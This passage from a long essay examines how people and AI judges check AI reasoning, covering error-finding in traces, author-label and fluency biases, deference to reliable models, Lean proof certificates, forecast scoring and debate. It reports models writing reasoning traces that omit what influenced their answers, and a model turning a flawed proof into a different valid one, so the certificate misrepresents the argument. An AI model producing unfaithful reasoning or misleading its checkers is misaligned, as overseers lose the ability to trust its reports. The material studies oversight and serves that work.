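| A plan, then its execution | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| A series of smaller problems | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| A general template, then its use | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |
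| Several solutions and a vote | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |

The planned format was the most popular, but it beat plain reasoning by only two votes, and five participants had no preference. Readers suspected a problem in 22 of the 24 faulty plain traces and 23 of the 24 faulty planned ones, but they found the error in 21 of the plain traces (88%) and only 12 of the planned ones (50%). These percentages are out of all the faulty traces in each format, whereas Lim and colleagues scored location only when a reader had picked a particular step. Perhaps a reader who sees a plan and then its execution has more places to look for the source of a mistake.

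That gap is probably too large to be chance, but the gap in false alarms is only three traces and could easily be chance. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, so some of the false alarms came from readers who were unsure rather than wrong. Of the 21 readers who found the error in a plain trace, only 10 correctly said what kind of error it was.

These conditions were favourable for finding errors. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, and the researchers used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. The planted errors were either wrong calculations or premises that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Nearly everyone recognizes both as mistakes once they notice them. The evaluator who judges treatments by counting recoveries would spot a wrong sum in a trace, but she would accept a trace that counted recoveries correctly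 and concluded that the treatment worked. Lim and colleagues' results therefore show how well readers find errors that break rules they already accept, but not how often readers miss errors they share with a model.

### Errors in long traces

Traces for hard problems are far longer. On competition mathematics, one model in *ReasoningFlow* averaged more than 450 steps, although the researchers counted some parts of sentences as separate steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a trace and explain their causes. Several complained that it was too long and repetitive. Four couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model had corrected itself or changed direction. Some checked steps with a web search or their own knowledge rather than relying on the trace alone.

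A reader of a long trace also has to decide whether an error matters. Only 14.4% of the faulty steps in *ReasoningFlow* led to a wrong answer. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and the rest were unused, meaning that they had no connection to the final answer. Models often corrected themselves along the way. Among the steps that a model explicitly corrected, 64% had been right before the correction and 84% were right afterwards. (Some of the corrections were evidently unnecessary.)

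A model's comments on its own work can help a reader decide which steps to check first. Steps that reasoning models commented on favourably were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for steps with unfavourable comments. Readers still need to check the steps with favourable comments, since more than a fifth of them were wrong.

*ReasoningFlow* used AI models to label the connections in the text, so an "unused" error is one that the written argument for the answer doesn't rely on. The error may still have influenced the model, just as "let me break this down" influenced the sentence about James's sprints. An evaluator who wants to know whether the argument holds can ignore a false step that the conclusion doesn't need, but she can't ignore it if she wants to know why the model reached that conclusion.

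### Checking an argument without knowing its cause

Readers can check a step in a model's written reasoning without being able to tell what process produced it, because the two tasks require different evidence. To check the step, a reader needs the step itself, its premises and a rule connecting them, and all but the rule are usually on the page. Learning what caused the step requires knowing what the model would have written under different conditions, which a single trace can't show.

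Suppose a model receives the table of treated and untreated patients, along with a note that the hospital's director thinks the treatment is useless. In its written reasoning, the model finds that the two recovery rates are equal and concludes that the data show no sign of an effect. The evaluator can confirm every step, but she can't tell whether the model would have been as careful if the director had been enthusiastic, or whether it would have pointed to the 581 recoveries as evidence that the treatment works. The written reasoning is enough if she only needs to know what this table shows, but to trust the model with other tables, she also needs to know how it responds to directors' opinions.

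A trace that mentions an influence can still be useful evidence of how the model reached its answer. If the model writes that it will agree with the director because he is in charge, the evaluator has good reason to worry. But a trace that never mentions him shouldn't reassure her, because about three in ten of the influenced traces in Young's experiment left out what had changed the answer.

People's explanations of their own reasoning may be inaccurate too, as with the manager who remembers thinking only about merit, so an unfaithful trace doesn't show that a model reasons worse than a person. But people often explain a decision after making it, while a model writes its trace before its answer and can use the trace to reach that answer, which makes the trace part of the reasoning in those cases. We also have a lifetime's practice in guessing why people say what they say, and Levy and colleagues'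 results suggest that this practice helps little with a model.

Levy and colleagues go further and conclude that reasoning models use language under very different rules from ours. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't test whether readers can tell which of a person's sentences influenced the later ones, and readers might do badly at that too. The same test would be very hard to run on people, since nobody can delete one sentence from a colleague's thoughts and see how she continues without it. Researchers can do this to a model, and they can also change the director's note and ask again. An evaluator who doubts a model's account can therefore test it more directly than she could test a colleague's.

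## How author labels, polish and prior belief change the verdict

An evaluator can check a written argument without knowing how the model produced it, but irrelevant factors may still affect her verdict. These include who she knows or thinks wrote it, how fluent the writing is, and the opinion she often already has of the conclusion. If the author is a model, knowing that it is usually right may also influence her.

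### The same fallacies under different labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half of each person's 32 comments contained a fallacy, an argument that may persuade people but doesn't support its conclusion. One fallacious comment argued that people in Nepal should keep to their traditional fear of snakes because it had saved many lives for so long.

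Five groups of participants saw the same comments, all of which people had written with AI assistance. One group read that a human had written them, another that an AI had, a third that a human had with help from AI, and a fourth that an AI had with help from a human. The fifth group read nothing about the author.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. They averaged 3.37 when labelled as the work of a human with AI assistance, about the same as with the human label, but only 2.59 when labelled as the work of an AI with human assistance. This may be because participants described the human with AI assistance as having ideas that AI then polished, and the AI with human assistance as having ideas that a person then refined.

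The group without a label suggests that the gap between 3.35 and 2.53 reflects leniency towards people, with little or no prejudice against AI. Fallacious comments were rated no higher without a label than with the AI label, whereas the human label raised their ratings by almost a point. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, although their average of 3.84 left room to move in either direction. People who were prejudiced against AI would presumably have marked down its sound comments too.

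Participants who saw no label may have suspected that an AI wrote the comments, so their ratings may not be a neutral baseline. But the comments did contain fallacies, so the lower ratings were more accurate.

Participants in the two groups with a mainly human author also finished sooner, averaging 25 minutes instead of 28. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that the label replaced some of the checking, though these participants may have found less to object to. The two groups were about as confident as the other groups with labels. Because of the bias blind spot, evaluators are unlikely to notice how a label affects their own marks.

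Nahar and colleagues also gave three language models the same comments, labels and instructions. No label reliably changed the models' ratings compared with any other, but the models differed in how far apart they placed sound and fallacious comments:

| Evaluator | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |
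| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| People, human label | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |

The 3.84 figure is people's average for sound comments across all the labels. By this rough measure, people who saw no label distinguished good arguments from bad ones better than any of the three models, and people who saw the human label did worse than all three. People were also lenient towards different fallacies than the models were. They were lenient towards hasty generalizations and false dilemmas (offering two choices when there are more), while the models were lenient towards arguments that something is good because it is natural or traditional.

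### Labels in judgements of style

Author labels sometimes change models' verdicts. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tested 556 people and 13 models with passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story in 99 ways. GPT-4 had rewritten the story in 30 of those styles. For each of the 30, the evaluators chose the better example of the style from Queneau's version (in English translation) and GPT-4's.

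People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels therefore raised that share by 13.7 percentage points. Among the models, it raised the share by 34.3 points, from 29.8% to 64.1%, and each of the 13 models was affected more than people were on average. This experiment can't distinguish leniency towards people from harshness towards AI, because choosing one passage meant rejecting the other.

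In a second experiment with 14 models, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, a model had explained its choice between the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with the labels swapped. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs, and its reasons often changed too. For example, one model praised the phonetic spelling in the human version of a Cockney monologue when the labels were correct, while another called that version nearly incomprehensible when they were swapped. When both explanations in a pair discussed whether the passages obeyed the rules of the style, that argument favored a different passage after the swap 30.1% of the time.

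One style was the lipogram, which leaves out a chosen letter, so anyone could check whether a text followed the rule. GPT-4's attempt to avoid "e" used the letter nine times. Models chose this attempt in 11 of 38 trials when they knew that an AI had written it, and in 23 of 36 when they thought a human had. One model praised it for leaving out the letter. Among people, 12 of 31 chose it when told that an AI had written it, and 6 of 33 when told that a human had. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people rely less on who the author is when they can easily see a mistake. Fallacies are harder to see, and even expert annotators often disagreed about them in the collection that Nahar and colleagues used.

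The task may also explain why the models followed labels in one study and not in the other. Nahar and colleagues had them rate the logic of one comment at a time, while Haverals and Martin had them choose between two passages with opposite labels, which was mostly a matter of taste. The two studies also used different models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes other experiments in which AI judges followed labels. In one, the judges gave blog posts higher scores under Claude's name and lower scores under Gemini's. An AI judge that ignored labels on one task may therefore follow them on another.

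People don't always favour human authors. Nahar and colleagues cite studies in which people making decisions relied on AI or even preferred it, particularly when they thought it more capable. They also cite Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. An AI label could count against an essay but in favour of a calculation. An author's record can be fair evidence about whether a claim is true, but it can't show whether a conclusion follows from the stated premises.

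### Fluent and complete-looking answers

The writing can sway even an evaluator who doesn't know the author. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators marked answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds, without being told which chatbot had written what. Two analysts marked the same answers and then looked for patterns in what the evaluators had missed.

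One prompt asked for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with travel possible only in mid-May. Le Chat suggested three cherry blossom festivals outside those dates and mentioned only at the end that the blossom has usually gone by mid-May. Evaluators rarely reported such misplaced information and tended to treat additional details as a bonus. The festivals and the warning each read well alone, so a reader would have to compare them to see that the plan made no sense.

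Long answers also looked more credible to evaluators, one of whom complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. When asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but Gemini's answer was not correspondingly better. Evaluators tended to trust an answer more if it had more references, whether or not the references were relevant or even existed. They also showed something like the halo effect, confusing qualities they were supposed to mark separately, such as correctness and depth, so a long answer could earn marks for correctness merely by covering a lot.

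In the last round, the researchers asked about things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. None of the evaluators reported this. Oliveira and colleagues count the answer as a clear failure, because a charter that doesn't exist can't have changed. That is a little severe, since a reader who had seen the correction might have found the list useful.

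The study covered answers to only 23 prompts, too few to show how common these mistakes are, and the evaluators and analysts all belonged to the research team. The researchers also never compared a polished answer with a plain one that said the same thing, so the evaluators may have missed errors because fluent writing reassured them or because errors are harder to find in a long text. Oliveira and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people trust longer answers more even when they are less accurate.

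### Conclusions that people already believe

Belief bias is the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion seems true, or to reject a good one because its conclusion seems false. In a classic experiment, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students four short passages and asked whether a certain conclusion necessarily followed from each. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true. One passage relied on two premises, which in simpler words were:

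- Nothing addictive is cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.

The premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be, but they don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes. If expensive cigarettes were addictive, but cheap ones and everything else were not, both premises would be true, yet every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

Here the valid conclusion sounds false and the invalid one sounds true. The researchers also used premises for which the valid conclusion was the believable one, so they could separate the effects of logic and belief. The students accepted these shares of the arguments:

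| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They still took some account of logic, since they accepted far more valid than invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable.

These figures seem to show that people stop checking an argument once they like its conclusion, and Trouche and his co-authors interpreted the earlier research the same way. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reached a different conclusion in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, using data from 22 studies with 993 people. People were more willing to accept an argument, valid or not, when its conclusion was believable, but they were not generally worse at telling valid arguments from invalid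 ones, although the effect varied with reasoning ability.

Both could be true if a reader forms a rough impression of each argument's strength, accepts those above a threshold, and lowers that threshold when the conclusion is believable. If the threshold falls far enough, she accepts nearly every argument with a believable conclusion, even though the valid ones still seem a little stronger to her. On this account, an evaluator who only becomes stricter about conclusions she likes will accept fewer bad arguments but also reject more sound ones.

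Relying on prior belief is often sensible. If an argument leads to an absurd conclusion, one of its premises is probably false, and an evaluator judging whether the conclusion is true should take that into account. The students were wrong to rely on prior belief because they had to decide only whether the conclusion followed from the premises. An AI judge may make the same mistake, since *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that an argument's content also affects how models reason.

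### Judging a model that is usually right

An evaluator with no opinion on a question may believe an answer because it comes from a reliable model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers chose questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four.

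People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. If they had copied the model's direct answer every time, they would have scored 75%. The published figures make it possible to work out where they lost ground. Participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model's direct answer was wrong, or 37.5%. To reach 71% overall, they must have been right about 82% of the time when the model was right. Compared with copying the model, they therefore

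- gained 0.25 × 0.375, or about 9 percentage points, by rejecting wrong answers
- lost 0.75 × 0.18, or about 13 percentage points, by rejecting right ones.

Participants had some ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A typical participant who began by giving an answer a 50% chance of being right would have raised this to about 82% when it was right. She would also have raised it, to about 69%, when the answer was wrong, though she should have lowered it.

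Half of the participants had first read arguments written by a model for each of the two answers, a setup similar to structured debate but simpler. When the model was wrong, these participants answered correctly more often than the others. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so another study needs to confirm it. The overall difference between the groups (73% against 69%) could be due to chance. Participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, probably because they trusted the model less and it was usually right.

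Questioning the model helped too. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. Catching contradictions won't work with a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

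Participants in the second study had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each considered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

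The list didn't help. Participants who had it scored 73% and the others 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert. In one question, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Both began with the same words, yet one suggestion was to check whether those words were correct. This check couldn't show which translation was better, but someone who found that the words were correct might still have trusted the model more.

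Participants became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because people seem to have counted support for any part of the model's answer as support for its conclusion. Some of the online evidence may also have been misleading, and the researchers don't report how people without the model did on the questions it got wrong. Ten people who researched the questions without AI scored 73% overall, so seeing the model's answers gave the others no clear advantage.

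In an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on general-knowledge questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many of the successful participants may have answered what they already knew and copied the model on the rest, which works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

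Someone who copies a reliable model will get most answers right but can't evaluate the model that way. An evaluator who always agreed with the model in these studies would have reported that it was right 100% of the time. The temptation to copy also grows as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time and a person wrongly rejects 18% of its correct answers, those rejections lower her score by 17 percentage points, while catching the model's errors can raise it by at most 5. She would score higher by always agreeing with the model, but she would then miss every error it makes.

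### Experts who noticed errors but kept their ratings

People who can judge the subject for themselves should be harder to mislead. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI judge's scores and explanations, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale, and analysed 26 of these planted errors.

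The experts disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They noticed 55% of the errors of four points, but only 29% of the errors of two points. Yet they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than after seeing a correct score (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad score without changing their own ratings.

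This is less of a failure than it sounds, because the experts had rated each video before they saw the AI's score. An expert whose first rating was right had no reason to change it when the AI was wrong. Of the ratings they revised after a planted error, 17% moved towards the wrong score, which is only about 11 of the 312 ratings. It is more worrying that they failed to object 56% of the time. A school that asked experts only to approve the AI's scores would have let most of the planted errors through.

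The experts could also have missed a real error by ignoring the AI. In a video about cell division, the narrator said that DNA copies itself at a stage when it has already been copied. The AI judge noticed the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one said they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

### What is new when the author is a machine

Teachers and journal reviewers already have to guard against a famous name, an elegant style or a conclusion they like. They can guard against belief bias in the same way when a machine wrote the argument, since a syllogism about cigarettes is equally valid whoever wrote it. Author labels have changed more, because readers would have learned nothing from a note that a human had written a comment when people wrote nearly everything. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, such a note worked like a credential.

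Polish is a weaker sign of knowledge in a model than in a person. Students who don't know a subject often write vaguely about it and give few references, so teachers have had some reason to associate fluent, detailed writing with understanding. But Le Chat wrote fluently about the nonexistent UNESCO charter, and even gave the month UNESCO had supposedly adopted it.

We also defer to human experts, but we usually have some idea of where their knowledge ends. A surgeon would probably refuse to choose between two Lojban translations. The models that Recchia and colleagues used answered questions about surgery, law and Lojban, and knowing that they were right three times out of four didn't help people identify the wrong answers. When many people defer to the same model, they also make the same mistakes. In the second study, most people who had seen GPT-4's answers scored within a few points of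 the model's own 75%. The ten people who worked without it scored from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 of the others.

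## Checks that do not depend on the evaluator's own standard

An evaluator who doesn't know who wrote an argument still judges it by her own standard. If she counts recoveries, she will count them in an anonymous text too. With other checks, part of the verdict depends on a computer program, a later event or people whose mistakes differ from hers. She still has to decide what to check and what the result means.

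### Proof checkers

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, for example, give 12 such pairs. According to OpenAI, mathematicians long believed that certain square grids were essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved them wrong. For large n, its arrangements have more of these pairs than the grids do, by a factor that grows as a fixed power of n.

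Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's full output, noted that people who had worked on the problem mostly shared Erdős's belief and so tried to prove it. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus quotes Bloom's remark that AI often succeeds by persisting with approaches that people dismiss as not worth their time. An expert who judged the model's early steps by her own sense of the problem might have told it to stop.

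External mathematicians checked this proof, and plby's *Erdos90* contains a version in Lean, a programming language in which people can write definitions, theorems and proofs. The author of a Lean proof first writes the theorem as a formal statement, then builds the proof, usually with short commands called tactics, which handle such things as routine algebra. Each tactic produces a fully detailed piece of proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems already proved. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how clumsy its style is or how surprising its conclusion is.

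A check that does not depend on the evaluator's own standard can let people trust a proof without reading it. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns the number of edges between the two corners of a flat-sided shape that are farthest apart. On a cube, which has six faces, that number is three. The conjecture was that, in any number of dimensions, this distance stays below some fixed polynomial (an expression such as n²d) in the number of faces n and the number of dimensions d. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it. OpenAI released a disproof in November 2026.

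Experts had disagreed about whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true, so the disproof overturned no consensus. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she believed the result because it had a Lean certificate, although she had not looked at the proof. An AI told her that the smallest of the shapes has 10^(10^19) dimensions, which would make it impossible to check the result by drawing them.

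Some proofs can only be checked by machine. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean code, more than anyone could digest, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Mathematicians checked it with several Lean proof checkers, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug.

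Mathematical proofs that haven't been formally checked in Lean seem to fail more often. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts and later withdrew three. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, all three lacked Lean proofs, though three cases are too few to measure the difference in failure rates.

### What a formal proof leaves to people

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to confirm that the two recovery rates in the treatment table are equal, and writes in Lean that 581/664 = 287/328. By default, Lean treats these as whole numbers and rounds division down, so both sides equal 0 and the kernel accepts the proof. It would also accept 1/664 = 327/328, although the first rate is close to 0 and the second is close to 1. She has to tell Lean to use fractions. The proof then shows that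 the rates are equal, because 581 × 328 and 664 × 287 both equal 190,568. It still doesn't show that the treatment works, because that conclusion depends on how the hospital chose the patients.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example of a complicated statement named "TheRiemannHypothesis" that is not the Riemann hypothesis. The maintainers of Lean's mathematical library have checked its statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. For other theorems, a Lean expert has to confirm the translation into Lean, which is much less work than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which a reader needs to check twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

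A formal statement can also be narrower than the theorem in the accompanying paper. The usual method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and one conjecture held that the exponent could be brought arbitrarily close to 2. A paper from OpenAI puts the limit at 9/4. The Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that the Lean version covers only calculations without division, while the paper's theorem also allows division. People therefore still have to check the written proof of the wider theorem.

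Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its proof may not be the one on the page. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a bad proof. The theorem was that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

and the bad proof factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1), which can't be negative when x ≥ −1. Bastounis and his co-authors asked the model to write the bad argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could conclude that the original argument was sound.

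Something similar happened with OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Bastounis and colleagues found that the argument in its Lean version differs from the paper's in places. In one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean code needs five. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. So the theorem holds, but people who want to learn from the written argument still have to check it themselves.

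The checker is also software and occasionally has bugs. With AI assistance, Ramana Kumar produced a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and published it in July 2026. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug that, according to Lean (2026), could make the kernel accept any theorem. According to a passage skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report. A separately written kernel called nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, and a determined cheat could have written a proof that exploited both. Checking a proof with several kernels therefore protects well against honest mistakes but somewhat less well against deliberate tricks.

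### Scored forecasts and research choices

Most reasoning is about matters that nobody can state as a theorem. If it leads to a prediction, though, an evaluator can wait for the result. Metaculus, a forecasting website, usually compares two forecasters by the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If those were p for one and r for the other, the first forecaster's lead on that question is

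100 × ln(p/r)

Suppose ten events each have a 70% chance of happening, and seven of them happen. Ana says 70% every time and Carl says 90%. On each event that happens, Carl scores 100 × ln(0.9/0.7), or about 25 points, more than Ana. On each of the other three, he gave the actual outcome 10% and Ana gave it 30%, so he scores about 110 points less. Over all ten events, his average score is about 15 points lower than hers.

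Overstating one's confidence lowers one's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who thinks an event has probability q but states p expects a score of q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q. Luck still matters in a short contest. Carl would beat Ana if at least nine of the ten events happened, and the chance of that is about 15%.

An evaluator can use the same rule to compare people with AI programs. If a team of professional forecasters leads a team of programs by 20 points per question, the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the programs did, because e^0.2 is about 1.22. With a one-point lead, the probability would be only about 1% higher.

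Forecasts can be checked against what happens, whether or not anyone finds the forecaster's arguments convincing. If AI programs forecast well, an evaluator who thought they reasoned badly would have to explain their success. People still have to choose the questions and decide what counts as a "yes", and a program that does well on elections and share prices may do badly on other subjects.

Researchers can judge a choice of experiment in the same way, by what it leads to. Suppose a model and several human experts work on the same open problem. Each designs experiments and draws conclusions, while one coding agent runs the experiments for everyone, so skill at programming makes no difference. The score is the progress each makes with a fixed amount of computing power, and it stays the same even if an expert finds the model's plans odd. The result does depend on which problem the researchers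 choose and what they count as progress.

Results of this kind show that a method is reliable, which is what Bishop and Trout ask of good reasoning. They don't show that any particular argument was sound, since a forecaster can be right for a bad reason. They also come too late for many purposes. A doctor can't wait ten years to learn whether a model's advice about a patient was good, and someone evaluating a forecast about the climate in 2100 probably won't live to check it.

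### Consistency tests

An evaluator can find some mistakes without waiting for outcomes, by asking questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. Suppose she asks a model, in separate conversations, how likely a regulator is to approve a new drug this year and how likely the regulator is not to. The model answers 70% and 50%, which add up to 120% instead of 100%.

She now knows how large the mistake is, at a minimum. If the evidence supports a probability q of approval, the two errors together are

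|0.7 − q| + |0.5 − (1 − q)| ≥ 0.2

whatever q is. At least one answer must therefore be wrong by 10 percentage points or more. She can work this out without knowing anything about the drug.

If the model had answered 60% and 40%, it would have passed. But if the regulator had already rejected the drug for the year, both answers would be badly wrong. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always passes this test but is useless. Scoring its forecasts would reveal this, since a forecaster who knew anything about the questions would soon score better.

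The same kind of test can expose a fault in the evaluator's own rule. She believes the treatment helps because most treated patients recovered. But most untreated patients recovered too (287 of 328), so by the same rule, leaving patients untreated also helps. The treatment can't make recovery both more and less likely than no treatment, so her rule must be faulty. She can discover this without being taught to compare rates.

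But she would have to think of asking the second question, and a community that always asks about treatments may never do so. A consistency test also relies on a norm, here one of logic or probability, though few people dispute those. And the test doesn't show which of the conflicting answers to give up, so she could keep her rule and decide that the untreated patients were a special case.

### Planted errors and hidden labels

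Planted errors test the evaluator instead of the model. Someone puts known mistakes into some answers, mixes these with sound ones, and counts how many mistakes the evaluator misses and how many sound answers she rejects. This gives her rates of false credit and false blame, so she doesn't have to rely on her own opinion of her carefulness, which is a poor guide because of the bias blind spot.

The first rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors she missed. If she finds a proportion d of the planted errors and m real ones, the total number of real errors should be about m/d. For example, if she finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, the estimated total is 30/0.75 = 40, so she missed about ten real errors.

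The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard for the evaluator to detect as the real ones. In the invented example of models A and B, the evaluators detected 90% of the errors they didn't share, and found 36 real errors in model A's answers. If all the planted errors were arithmetic slips, the evaluators might detect 90% of those too, and would estimate that model A had made 36/0.9 = 40 errors. It had actually made 200, including 160 that the evaluators shared and that planted arithmetic slips could not have revealed.

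A better test would include mistakes that many people make, such as predicting that the children of very tall parents will be just as tall for their generation. It would also include sound answers that look wrong. The answer key has to come from a calculation, a proof or a known outcome rather than the test writers' intuitions. Test writers who believe the gambler's fallacy, for example, will include the correct answer as one of the planted errors.

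Researchers can test whether an author's name affects evaluators' marks without knowing which marks are correct. They give the same text to two randomly chosen groups under different names, and any reliable difference between the groups' marks must come from the names. Nahar and colleagues used this method to find that a human label raised the ratings of fallacious comments by almost a point. The method measures the effect on a group rather than on one person, because anyone who rereads an argument under a second name has already seen it.

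Hiding the author's name removes its influence, unless the evaluator recognizes the author's style. But two groups shown different names can give the same mark and both be wrong. In Nahar and colleagues' study, the planted fallacies showed which group had judged better.

### Opposing arguments and panels

An evaluator may not think of the best objection to an argument she likes, so some researchers have a second model supply it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. In one pair of claims, the true one was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it dealt only with exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief about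 their topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

Some participants chose a claim, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two claims, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Other participants questioned a single copy, which argued for the true claim in some sessions and for the false one in others. Carro and colleagues also used individuals' answers to work out what small groups would have decided by voting after a debate.

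| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one side only | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first, fourth and fifth rows were statistically significant. Hearing one side didn't help, as we would expect if people couldn't tell whether an adviser was arguing for the truth.

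The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before people read the debate and 53 afterwards. Tossing a coin would give about 46, and 53 isn't reliably better than that. Reading the debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but by itself it left them not much better than chance at picking the true claim. The groups did better, though weighting their votes by confidence added little to a simple vote, apparently a gain of two groups out of 72.

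Confidence was a useful signal here. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But giving more weight to confident votes would make the result worse on a question where most people are confidently wrong, such as one about regression to the mean.

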